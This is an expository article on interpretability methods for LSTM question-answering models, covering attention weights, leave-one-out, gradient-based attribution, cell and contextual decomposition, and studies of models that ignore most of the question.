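# Interpreting LSTM question-answering models: attention weights, probes and individual neurons

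## How an LSTM answers a question

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent neural network that reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward from each word to the next. Gates control how much of the old memory is kept and how much new information is added. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design in 1997. In the second half of the 2010s, LSTMs were a standard part of question-answering systems, which take a question in ordinary language and return an answer, usually from a text supplied with the question.

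Anyone with a trained LSTM can print every number it computes, but the numbers are unlabeled, and even a small model produces a hundred or more of them after every word. Researchers tried several ways to explain what the model does. Some removed words from the input and measured how much the answer changed. Others looked at the weight the model puts on each word, or trained a second classifier to predict properties of the text from the network's memory. Others plotted the activity of single neurons (individual coordinates of the network's memory or output) as the model processed the text. *An Interactive Web-Interface for Visualizing the Inner Workings of the Question Answering LSTM* (Loginova and Neumann, 2018) describes a tool that draws heatmaps of this activity.

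As of October 2026, transformers, in which each word draws on the other words directly through attention, have replaced LSTMs in most question answering. The change was well under way when Abbasiantaeb and Momtazi (2020) surveyed the field in *Text-based Question Answering from Information Retrieval and Deep Neural Network Perspectives*. They credited pre-trained language models with great advances, including BERT, a transformer, and ELMo, which is made of LSTMs. Researchers are still studying newer recurrent designs such as xLSTM, which gives the LSTM different gates and a larger memory, and state-space models, which also carry a state of fixed size along the text.

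### What the systems had to answer

Question answering covers several tasks, and the form of the answer fixes what output there is to explain.

In the first form, the system chooses among candidate answers that people have already written. *SemEval-2015 Task 3* (Nakov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition on threads from Qatar Living, an online forum. In one thread, a user asks whether MarryBrown, a chicken restaurant, has any branch besides the one in Freej Nasser, where parking is difficult. Annotators marked four of the eight comments as good, including a report of a new branch in Najma, and four as bad, including a complaint that the gravy was out of stock. The following year's edition, described in *SemEval-2016 Task 3* (Nakov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2019), made this a ranking problem. The system scores the first ten comments in a question's thread and should place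 every good comment above the rest. Patra (2017) points out in *A Survey of Community Question Answering* that forum questions often run to several sentences and contain a lot of noise. Nobody guarantees that the answers are correct, either.

A second kind of question asks the model to fill in a blank. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, wanted a large training set when collections of real questions held only hundreds of examples. They made questions by blanking out one name in the bullet-point summaries that the CNN and Daily Mail websites print next to their articles. For example, "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says" goes with an article from which the reader can work out that X is Oisin Tymon. This gave them about a million questions. A model that had only learned which phrases are common in the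 Daily Mail would complete "Could Saccharin help beat X?" with "cancer" without reading the article, so they replaced every name with an arbitrary marker such as "ent193" and reshuffled the markers each time a question came up. Even with the markers, choosing the entity that a CNN article mentions most often gives the right answer 30.5% of the time.

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) presents bAbI, a collection of texts generated by a simulation much like an old text adventure game. Characters walk between rooms and pick things up, and the program generates a description of what happens and questions about it. The simulation has a vocabulary of 150 words and typically four people, six locations and three objects. Of the twenty tasks, the first needs one sentence of the story to answer the question, the second needs two and the third three. The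 program records which sentences contain the answer, which is convenient for interpretation.

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) includes a sample from the first bAbI task that will serve as the running example: "Sandra went to the garden. Daniel went to the garden. Where is Sandra?" The answer is "garden". Both people are in the same place, so a model that confused Sandra with Daniel would also get it right.

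The last form is marking a span, a stretch of words in the passage. For *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), paid workers wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlighted the answers, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 articles. The answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the single word "gravity", from a sentence that mentions water vapour falling under gravity. The reader has to see that "under" gives a cause here, not a place. The question comes with no list of options, so every stretch of the passage is a candidate.

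### Inside the LSTM

Before the network can read a word it needs the word as a vector, $x_t$, where $t$ counts positions in the text. After each word the LSTM holds two further vectors of equal length. The cell state $c_t$ is its internal memory. The hidden state $h_t$ is what it outputs, and the only one of the two that later layers read. Tan, dos Santos and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM-based Deep Learning Models for Non-factoid Answer Selection*, and Mohankumar and colleagues use the same update:

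$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$, which then stay the same for every word. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

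The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each coordinate of the cell state is kept at the current word. The vector $\tilde{c}_t$ holds proposed new content, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it is added. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. For example, if a coordinate of the cell state is 0.8, a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0 keep it at about 0.8, and it can stay there for many words. If the forget gate then drops to 0 and the input gate rises to 1 while the proposed content is −0.5, the coordinate becomes −0.5.

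When an output gate is near 0, that coordinate's hidden state is also near 0, even if its cell state is 0.8. A researcher who looks only at hidden states can therefore miss information that the network has kept. Each coordinate's gates also depend on the whole previous hidden state, through the matrices $U$. What one neuron does at a given word therefore depends on all the others, even though each has its own gates and its own sum.

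Many question-answering systems use a bidirectional LSTM, which runs two LSTMs over the same text, one from each end, and joins their outputs at every word. The joined vector at the first "garden" in the running example can then reflect the later sentence about Daniel. The state of a single forward LSTM at that word cannot, although its state at the second "garden" can still carry information about Sandra. In both cases, the vector at a word represents more than that word alone.

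### From hidden states to an answer

The simplest way to use an LSTM is to run it over the passage and the question as one sequence and predict the answer from its final output. Weston and colleagues tested a plain LSTM on bAbI with 1,000 training questions per task, and it reached 50% accuracy on the first task and 20% on the second. Hermann and colleagues identified the hidden vector's fixed width as a limitation, since it has to carry everything the answer may need from the passage, and the CNN articles in their collection average about 760 words. A model with attention instead keeps the hidden state of every passage word and uses all of them when it predicts the answer.

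Mohankumar and colleagues describe the procedure in a form that fits the running example. Counting punctuation, the passage has twelve tokens and the question has four.

One LSTM reads "Where is Sandra?" and the model keeps its last hidden state, $q$, as a summary of the question. A separate LSTM, running forward only, reads the passage and leaves twelve hidden states, $h_1$ to $h_{12}$. The model then compares each of them with the question and gives it a raw score:

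$$a_t = v^{\top} \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q + b)$$

Here $v$, $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$ are again learned in training. A softmax turns the raw scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(a_t)}{\sum_{j} \exp(a_j)}$$

Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that the first "garden" has a raw score of 3 and the other eleven tokens have 0. The first "garden" then gets a weight of about 0.65 and every other token about 0.03. Next comes the weighted sum of the hidden states:

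$$r = \sum_{t} \alpha_t h_t$$

A final matrix turns $r$ into one score per possible answer, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "garden" has the highest probability.

In this model, the passage LSTM runs without the question and the last layer receives only $r$, so changing "Sandra" to "Daniel" in the question can change the answer only by changing the twelve weights. Not all attention models have this restriction. Hermann and colleagues' Attentive Reader computes its weights in nearly the same way, from bidirectional LSTMs, but then combines $r$ with the question vector again before predicting the answer, so the question can also affect the answer without changing the weights. Their Impatient Reader differs more from this model, since it computes a new set of weights over the document at each word of the question.

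When the answer is a span of the passage, the model can score each position the same way, with one softmax for the span's first word and another for its last.

When the candidate answers already exist, as with forum comments, the last step is different because the system has to compare two texts. Tan and colleagues' QA-LSTM passes the question and each candidate through the same bidirectional LSTM. It pools the outputs for each text into one vector, by averaging them or by taking the largest value of each coordinate. It then scores the candidate by cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Using one network for both texts worked significantly better than using two. Tan and colleagues explain that with a shared network, each coordinate stands for the same LSTM output in both vectors, so it makes sense to compare them coordinate by coordinate.

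Training works on triples of a question $q$, a correct answer $a_+$ and a wrong answer $a_-$ drawn at random:

$$L = \max\{0,\; M - \cos(q, a_+) + \cos(q, a_-)\}$$

The margin $M$ was 0.2. If the correct answer scores 0.7 and the wrong one 0.6, the loss is 0.1 and training pushes the two scores apart. Once the correct answer leads by 0.2 or more, the loss is zero and the triple does not contribute to the weight update.

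In the version with attention, the model uses the question vector to compute a weight for each word of the candidate, with a formula like the one above, and multiplies each output vector by its weight before pooling. Average pooling then gives the same cosine similarity as a weighted sum, because dividing a vector by the number of words doesn't change its direction and cosine similarity depends only on direction.

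Tan and colleagues tested these variants on InsuranceQA, where the system picks an answer from a pool of 500. Questions average 7 words and answers 94, so most of a correct answer may have little to do with the question. Attention raised accuracy on the first test set from 58.2% to 68.1% with average pooling, and from 63.1% to 63.7% with max pooling. Max pooling alone apparently provides a good part of the improvement that attention brings to average pooling, which is a reason to be cautious about treating the attention weights as the place where the model picks its answer.

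The LSTM underneath matters as well. Mohankumar and colleagues report 99.1% on the first bAbI task for an LSTM with attention. When they put attention on a multilayer perceptron, a network that handles each word without its context, accuracy was 42.0%. This is about what one should expect. The bare word "garden" contains no trace of who went there, and only a state that has passed through "Sandra went to the" can link the two. (The 99.1% is also far above Weston and colleagues' 50%, but the two teams trained different models in different set-ups, so attention may not account for the whole gap.)

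Accuracy drops quickly on harder questions. The same type of model scored 40.1% on the bAbI task that needs two sentences, 47.7% on the one that needs three, and 63.1% on the CNN questions. Because these models get most two-sentence questions wrong, explaining how one of them answered such a question will usually mean explaining a mistake.

### What there is to explain

"Why did the model answer 'garden'?" can be a request for at least three different things.

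Explaining an LSTM's answer may mean identifying which words in the input affected the output. One could delete "Sandra" from the passage, or the whole second sentence, and see whether the probability of "garden" drops.

Explaining how an LSTM answers a question may also mean finding out what information it stored in its hidden states between input and answer. For example, the hidden state after the twelfth token may still record where Sandra is, or only where Daniel is. The model may not use everything it stores. In Mohankumar and colleagues' model, the passage LSTM runs without access to the question, so its hidden states can't depend on which person the question is about. For the model to do well on questions about either person, those states have to carry Daniel's location somewhere among them, even when the question is only about Sandra.

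The question may also be about how the state changed from word to word. For example, one coordinate might jump at "Sandra", hold its value through "went to the" and drop at the full stop. We can know how the state changed without knowing which words were important or which facts were stored, and vice versa. For instance, a neuron's value can change sharply at a word without affecting the answer.

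An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights count as explanations. Mohankumar and colleagues define both terms more narrowly for these weights. They call the weights faithful if a higher weight implies a greater impact on the prediction, and plausible if they offer a justification that people can understand.

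In the running example, a plausible display can easily be unfaithful, and an implausible one can be faithful. Almost any reader will accept a display that highlights the first "garden", because a person would look there. The model may nevertheless have taken its answer from the second "garden", and nobody could tell from the correct output. A display that highlights the first full stop looks like an error but may be faithful, because the hidden state there comes after the whole of "Sandra went to the garden" and may well be where the network stores the sentence's content. Readers can judge plausibility from the highlighted text alone, but to find out which display is faithful, someone has to change the input or something inside the network and see whether the answer changes.

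## Measuring which input words change the answer

People often assign blame by asking what would have happened if the suspected cause had been absent, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. An attribution applies this idea to a model's answer by giving each input word a score for how much it contributed. Computing these scores doesn't require knowing what the hidden states represent, and anyone who doubts that a word matters can change it and run the model again.

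### Removing one word at a time

The most direct attribution is leave-one-out, which removes one word and measures how far the output changes. It comes from Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, who erased words, and also hidden units, from models that classify text. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define the score of word $t$ as the drop in the probability of the model's original answer $y$:

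$$s_t = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

Here $x$ is the full input and $x_{\setminus t}$ is the input without word $t$. An input of $n$ words needs $n$ extra runs of the model.

Suppose a model gives "garden" a probability of 0.95 in the running example about Sandra and Daniel. The numbers in this table are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Word removed | Probability of "garden" | Score |
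|---|---|---|
| "Sandra" in the passage | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| First "garden" | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Second "garden" | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| First "the" | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| "Sandra" in the question | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The first "garden" has the highest score, but 0.15 is low for the word that contains the answer, because the second "garden" is still there when the first is removed. If removing both lowered the probability to 0.10, their joint score would be 0.85, while their separate scores add up to 0.19. Leave-one-out underrates any word whose information is repeated elsewhere in the text. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by using reinforcement learning to train a second system to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision.

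The low score for "Sandra" in the question could also mean either that the model does not use the name or that the name does not matter because both people are in the same place. Changing the second sentence to "Daniel went to the kitchen" would distinguish these cases. If removing "Sandra" from the question still made no difference, the model would not be using the name.

Scores can also be negative, which means the model does better without the word. Li and colleagues found many negative scores in a bidirectional LSTM that rates movie reviews. The model was more confident of the correct, positive label for "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" when they erased "bonehead". Leave-one-out is therefore useful for finding the words that cause a mistake.

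One can remove a word from an LSTM's input by deleting it, so that the network takes one fewer step, or by replacing its vector with zeros. With zeros, the network still takes a step for that word, which can change the cell state, so the two methods can give different scores.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient gives a cheaper estimate. It measures how fast the output would change if one nudged the input very slightly, and the network can compute it for all words at once, in a single pass forward and a single pass back. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, borrowed the idea from research on image recognition. If $F$ is the model's score for an answer, the saliency of word $t$ is

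$$\left| \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t} \right|$$

Saliency has one value for each coordinate of a word's vector, so the heatmaps show each word as a row of 60 cells. For the sentence "I hate the movie", a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM all had high saliency for "hate", and the bidirectional LSTM had almost none for the other words.

To get one signed number per word, many researchers instead multiply the gradient by the word's vector, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the results. This "gradient × input" score estimates how much $F$ would fall if the vector were set to zero, and the estimate is exact if the model is linear. Feng and colleagues used it in place of leave-one-out because it selected the same words for removal in their experiments.

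Neural networks are not linear, however, so saliency can miss words that affect the output. The 2015 paper on saliency contains an example. Given "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the plain recurrent network had high saliency only in the second clause. Yet it correctly classified the whole sentence as very negative, and it confidently classified the second clause alone as positive. The network must have used "I hate the movie", even though the heatmap doesn't show this.

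Sundararajan and colleagues explain one way that an input can matter and still have a gradient of zero. Suppose a function rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the function is saturated. Its gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. A softmax that gives "garden" a probability of 0.999 is similarly close to flat, so an input word can get a tiny gradient because the probability is already close to 1.

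Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from an uninformative input $x'$, called the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, collecting gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The index $i$ runs over all coordinates of all word vectors, and a word's score is the sum of its coordinates' scores. In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

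The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. If the running example has a probability of 0.95 for "garden" and the baseline has 0.20, the word scores sum to 0.75. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over discrete steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it is so far from linear.

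A black picture is an obvious baseline for images, but it's much less clear how to represent an absent sentence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend vectors of zeros. They acknowledge that these are not a valid input to a text model, but argue that they work because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, applied the method to LSTMs on reviews and got reasonable values only after long experimentation and correspondence with its inventors. They ended up using a row of full stops as the baseline, and numerical problems still made about 6% of their Yelp reviews unusable.

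### Splitting an LSTM's output into one contribution per word

The methods so far treat the network as a function from inputs to outputs and would work on almost any neural network. *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (Murdoch and Szlam, 2017) uses the LSTM's equations instead.

Take an LSTM that reads $T$ words and passes its last hidden state directly to a softmax. Let $w_k$ be the row of the final matrix that produces the score for answer $k$. The softmax computes $\exp(w_k h_T)$ for every answer and divides by the total. Since $h_T = o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)$ and the cell state starts at zero, one can write $\tanh(c_T)$ as the sum of its changes from word to word:

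$$\tanh(c_T) = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \big[ \tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1}) \big]$$

All the intermediate terms cancel. Putting this sum into the exponent turns it into a product with one factor per word:

$$\exp(w_k h_T) = \prod_{j=1}^{T} \beta_{k,j}, \qquad \beta_{k,j} = \exp\Big( w_k \big[ o_T \odot (\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1})) \big] \Big)$$

A factor of 1 means word $j$ made no difference to answer $k$. A factor of 2 doubles $\exp(w_k h_T)$, and a factor below 1 counts against the answer.

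Murdoch and Szlam found that this version, which they call the cell-difference score, flags many words that don't matter. It credits a word with what the network wrote into the cell state at that word, even if the network erased it later. Suppose a coordinate goes to 0.8 at the first word, and at the second word, which is the last, the forget gate drops to 0 and the network writes −0.5. The first word gets a change of $\tanh(0.8) \approx 0.66$, even though nothing from it is left at the end, and the second gets $\tanh(-0.5) - \tanh(0.8) \approx -1.13$.

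The second version, the additive cell decomposition, follows each word's contribution through the later forget gates. Applying the update $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$ repeatedly gives

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_j, \qquad e_j = f_{j+1} \odot \cdots \odot f_T \odot i_j \odot \tilde{c}_j$$

so $e_j$ is the part of the final cell state that the network wrote at word $j$ and has kept. The word scores then follow as before, with the running total $e_1 + \dots + e_j$ in place of $c_j$. In the small example, the first word now gets 0 and the second gets $\tanh(-0.5) \approx -0.46$.

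Both versions are exact, in that the factors multiply to the model's true output. But the score for word $j$ measures what the network writes at that word, which also depends on all the words before it. If an LSTM records that Sandra is in the garden only when it reaches the full stop, the score for that fact goes to the full stop, even though "Sandra" may have been essential to what was written. The derivation also doesn't carry over directly to a model with attention, where words affect the answer through the attention weights as well.

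#### Turning the scores into rules

To test the scores, Murdoch and Szlam used them to build a much simpler classifier. They looked for consecutive words with factors above 1.1. To score a phrase, they multiplied its words' factors for one class, averaged the product over every occurrence of the phrase, and divided by the same average for the other class. They then ranked the phrases by score. The classifier goes down the list to the first phrase that appears in the text and returns that phrase's class.

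They applied this to WikiMovies, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about films, each paired with Wikipedia articles that contain the answer. Their LSTM first encodes the question as a vector, which is appended to every word vector of the article. At each entity in the article, such as a person or a genre, it predicts whether that entity is the answer, and the entity with the highest probability is chosen. The phrases therefore had to end at an entity, and a placeholder could stand for any entity. For questions about a film's writer, one of the top patterns was "written by" followed by the placeholder.

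The table gives the percentage of questions for which the top answer was correct, for the LSTM and for rules that they extracted with three different scores:

| Question type | LSTM | Rules: additive decomposition | Rules: cell difference | Rules: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 80.1 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 57.4 |
| Director of a film | 88 | 86 | 85 | 45 |
| Genre of a film | 72 | 65 | 42 | 21 |
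| Films with a given actor | 82 | 78 | 77 | 78 |

A list of phrases came within two points of the previous best system, a memory network that had reached 76.2%. Comparing the three kinds of rules is more informative than their absolute performance, because the extraction procedure is nearly the same in each case and the gaps mostly reflect the word scores. Any of the three scores works for films with a given actor, but the choice makes a large difference for genres.

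The experiment is limited as evidence about how the LSTM works because Murdoch and Szlam compare accuracies, and two systems can be right equally often for different reasons. A stricter test would count how often the rules and the LSTM give the same answer, including wrong answers. Their own examples from movie reviews show the two systems disagreeing. The rules treat "gets the job done" as a sign of praise or blame regardless of the rest of the sentence, unlike the LSTM, which correctly labelled "Still, it gets the job done — a sleepy afternoon rental" as negative where the rules failed.

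#### Contextual decomposition

A year later, Murdoch and colleagues published a successor that scores phrases as well as words. Contextual decomposition splits every hidden state into two parts:

$$h_t = h_t^{\text{phrase}} + h_t^{\text{rest}}$$

The first part comes from the chosen phrase alone, and the second from everything that involves other words. The two are hard to separate because the gates multiply contributions from different words and pass them through nonlinear functions. The method approximates each nonlinear function by a sum with one term per contribution, averaging over the possible orders of adding them. It can then multiply out the gates and assign each product to one of the two parts.

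In the phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition gives "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. The four older methods that Murdoch and colleagues tested, including integrated gradients and cell decomposition, rate "favorite" as neutral or negative, apparently because the whole phrase is negative. Unlike cell decomposition, contextual decomposition is partly approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on the method, notes that it cannot compute a word's exact effect on the predicted label. Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition only on sentiment.

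### Questions that models answer without reading them

The strongest case for attribution in question answering is that it has exposed models that get the right answer while ignoring most of the question. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) applied integrated gradients to three systems in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*. One of the systems uses an LSTM to read a question about a picture and chooses among 3,000 common answers, with 61.1% accuracy.

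The system was shown a photograph of a building and asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" It correctly answered "very". Only a few words in the question, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores, so Mudrakarta and colleagues changed some of the others. The system still answered "very" when they asked how spherical the bricks were and when they asked "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

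They then checked whether this was a general pattern. They ranked words by how often each had the top score in a question, then deleted all but the highest-ranked words from the questions. With only the word "color" left, the system kept more than half of its original accuracy. However, it kept 44.3% even with empty questions, so it evidently gets many answers from the picture alone. In another test, they replaced the subject of each correctly answered question with an unrelated noun that usually gets a low score, such as "copyrights" or "tweet". The answer stayed the same 75.6% of the time.

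The study's most convincing evidence that the scores predict which harmless-looking words lower accuracy comes from a controlled experiment. Mudrakarta and colleagues put phrases without content in front of the questions. Three of the phrases, including "in not a lot of words", used high-scoring words, and each cut accuracy to between 31.7% and 35.5%. Three similar phrases built from low-scoring words, such as "tell me", left it between 49.8% and 55.7%. When a question counted as correct only if the system got it right with each of the three phrases in a group, accuracy was 19% for the high-scoring group and 46.9% for the low-scoring group.

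A SQuAD system that uses convolutions and self-attention instead of an LSTM gave a similar result. Earlier researchers had fooled such systems by adding a misleading sentence to the paragraph. In 1,000 attempts, this attack failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 40% of the time otherwise.

Feng and colleagues instead removed the words with the lowest scores. Their SQuAD model was DrQA's document reader, a bidirectional LSTM. They left the paragraph unchanged and deleted the least important word of the question, then recomputed the scores and deleted the next, for as long as the model selected exactly the same span. They tried several orders of deletion to help find the shortest version of each question, which averaged 2.27 words.

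One question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

Unlike the model, people did much worse on the reduced questions than on the full ones. On a sample of questions that the model had answered correctly, crowd workers' F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.58 on the full questions to 31.72 on the reduced ones. When other workers compared the reduced questions with versions cut to the same length at random, they preferred the reduced ones 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

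The supposedly important words turn out to be nonsense, which Feng and colleagues blame on the model, though a critic could take it as a refutation of attribution. One of their questions asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the accompanying paragraph mentions two teams. The first word removed is "Broncos". No human reader could then say which team the question is about, but the model's confidence hardly changes. The low score for "Broncos" is therefore implausible to a human but faithful to the model, which doesn't need the name here. They think the underlying fault is overconfidence, because normal training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about a meaningless question.

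They tested this by training the models further so that reduced questions would produce spread-out probabilities instead of a confident answer. Accuracy on SQuAD rose slightly, from 77.41% to 78.03%, and the average reduced question grew to 4.97 words. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", and the crowd workers' F1 on reduced questions rose to 51.61. Further training on randomly shortened questions brought no such improvement. These results support the diagnosis, but the further training changed the models, so explaining the new models doesn't explain the original ones.

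Some of their evidence does count against the scores themselves. In a question about which company won free advertisement, "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score at one step. Removing the lowest-scoring word gave "advertisement" the lowest score. A heatmap of such scores may be accurate for the exact sentence the model was given, but it is a poor guide to what the model does with a nearly identical one.

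### Unnatural inputs and conflicting scores

Deleting a word can produce text that a model doesn't see in training, such as "Sandra went to the. Daniel went to the garden." If the probability of "garden" drops, the missing word may have been important, or the model may handle broken text badly. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this problem for images with altered pixels. They could think of no experiment that separates the effects of strange inputs, a badly behaved model and a bad attribution method, so they chose their method by listing properties that a good attribution should have, such as completeness.

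The objection also applies to integrated gradients, because the points on its path are word vectors shrunk towards the baseline, and these generally don't correspond to any word. Cell decomposition avoids it because it only rearranges numbers from one ordinary run of the model. Another way to address the objection is to swap words instead of deleting them. Replacing "Sandra" with "Mary" in the passage leaves a normal sentence and still removes the information about Sandra, but it answers the narrower question of whether the model distinguishes Sandra from Mary.

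The methods also give different results from one another. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where both baselines are 0 and the actual values are $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. The output is 1. Integrated gradients gives all of the credit to $x_1$, because a small change in $x_2$ would have no effect anywhere along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over both orders, gives each input 1/2. Leave-one-out gives each input 1, because the output falls to 0 when either is reset to 0. All three results are calculated correctly, but the methods differ in how they weigh the fact that both inputs are necessary against the fact that only $x_1$ limits the output. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring their integrated gradients result to the Shapley–Shubik one is "somewhat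 subjective".

It would help to have a correct answer to compare with, and researchers have had to improvise one. Murdoch and colleagues compared word scores from their LSTMs with the coefficients of logistic regression, a simple model whose word weights anyone can read off:

| Method | Correlation, movie reviews | Correlation, Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.375 | 0.336 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 |
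| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 |

Gradient × input comes last on both collections, but the best method differs between them. Agreement with logistic regression is also a questionable standard. The LSTM was more accurate on both collections, so it must treat some words differently, and a perfect correlation would be a bad sign. The table mostly measures whether the scores look sensible. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, observe that evaluating visualizations is difficult and often goes no further than a few examples. The same problem affects attempts to judge attention weights by their agreement with gradients or leave-one-out.

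Recent benchmarks apply the same methods to the internal components of transformer language models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports average scores over tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions: 0.46 for gradient × input, 1.30 for integrated gradients with ten steps and 1.29 with thirty. Averaging gradients along a path instead of using a single gradient evidently still makes a large difference there, but increasing the steps from ten to thirty hardly matters. The methods may rank differently when applied to the words that an LSTM reads.

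For a particular question-answering model, the prefix experiment is a more direct check than any general ranking. The researcher computes the scores, uses them to predict which changes to the question will alter the answer and which will not, and then makes both kinds of change.

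## Attention weights as explanations

Most attribution methods need extra runs of the model or a separate calculation, and researchers have to choose among them. A model with attention has to compute a weight for each word to produce its answer, so displaying the weights requires no extra computation. Unlike leave-one-out scores, the weights are also a step in the model's own computation. When Hermann and colleagues introduced the Attentive Reader, they shaded the words of news articles by weight and interpreted each weight as the degree to which the network attends to that word.

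### Weights that fall on relevant text

To measure what attention contributed, Hermann and colleagues also trained a Uniform Reader, which is the same network with every attention weight equal. It answered 39.4% of the CNN test questions correctly, against 63.0% for the Attentive Reader. A rule that always picks the article's most frequently mentioned entity, excluding any mentioned in the question, gets 39.3%. The network clearly needs unequal weights to do better than this rule, but that doesn't mean the heat map for a particular answer explains that answer.

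One of the heat maps covers an article about a sailor who died in a parachute accident. The question is "ent119 identifies deceased sailor as X, who leaves behind a wife". Hermann and colleagues note that finding the name requires connecting "killed" in the article with "deceased" in the question, and "he" with the man mentioned earlier. The heat map can't show whether the model made these connections, because it only marks positions. A model that picked any name close to "identified" could put its weight in the same place. Hermann and colleagues think their model partly relies on how close a candidate is to words from the question.

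Heat maps can also suggest where a mistake came from. For "ent77's X denies claim", the Attentive Reader chose ent1 instead of ent74. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the question was too short to give the model enough information, and that the model responded to the word "claims" near ent1. The Impatient Reader, which computes new weights at each word of the question, spreads them fairly arbitrarily at first and settles on the right entity only after it has read enough of the question.

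The weights look sensible on forum questions too. In *Recurrent Neural Network Encoder with Attention for Community Question Answering*, Hsu, Zhang and Glass (2016) used one LSTM to read the question and a second, which receives information from the first, to read a comment. The second LSTM's last state sets a weight for each word of the question. When the comment was about snorkelling off the coast of Dukhan, the weight fell mainly on "place for snorkeling". In a 63-word question, it fell on phrases about hectic driving in Doha and the cost of car insurance. Words such as "I" and "to" got very little weight, as did a string of question marks in another post.

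Hsu and colleagues picked these examples at random, which is better than choosing the most appealing ones, but attention improved their system only slightly on this task. Mean average precision, a measure of how well the system ranks a thread's comments, rose from 0.6175 to 0.6239. The final classifier also receives the second LSTM's last state, which can carry information about the question, so words with low attention weights can still affect the result.

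MovieQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about films, allows a larger check because annotators marked the sentences of each plot summary that one needs for the answer. For the question "Where does Sam marry Rosie?", the relevant sentence is the one in which the Hobbits return to the Shire. Blohm, Jagfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, ranked the sentences by their models' sentence-level attention scores and averaged the results over nine LSTM models:

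| Validation questions | Relevant sentence ranked first |
|---|---|
| All | 71.31% |
| Answered correctly | 79.35% |
| Answered incorrectly | 34.49% |

Attention to the wrong sentence could be either a cause or an effect of a wrong answer. The attention scores depend partly on the answer the model selected, and a wrong answer will naturally match some other sentence better.

Deleting text gives firmer evidence. When Blohm and colleagues removed the plot sentence with the highest attention weight, the accuracy of the LSTM models fell from over 80% to 32.61%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five candidates. The highly weighted sentences evidently contained information that the models needed. One of the researchers still got 55% right when answering twenty questions without the crucial sentence.

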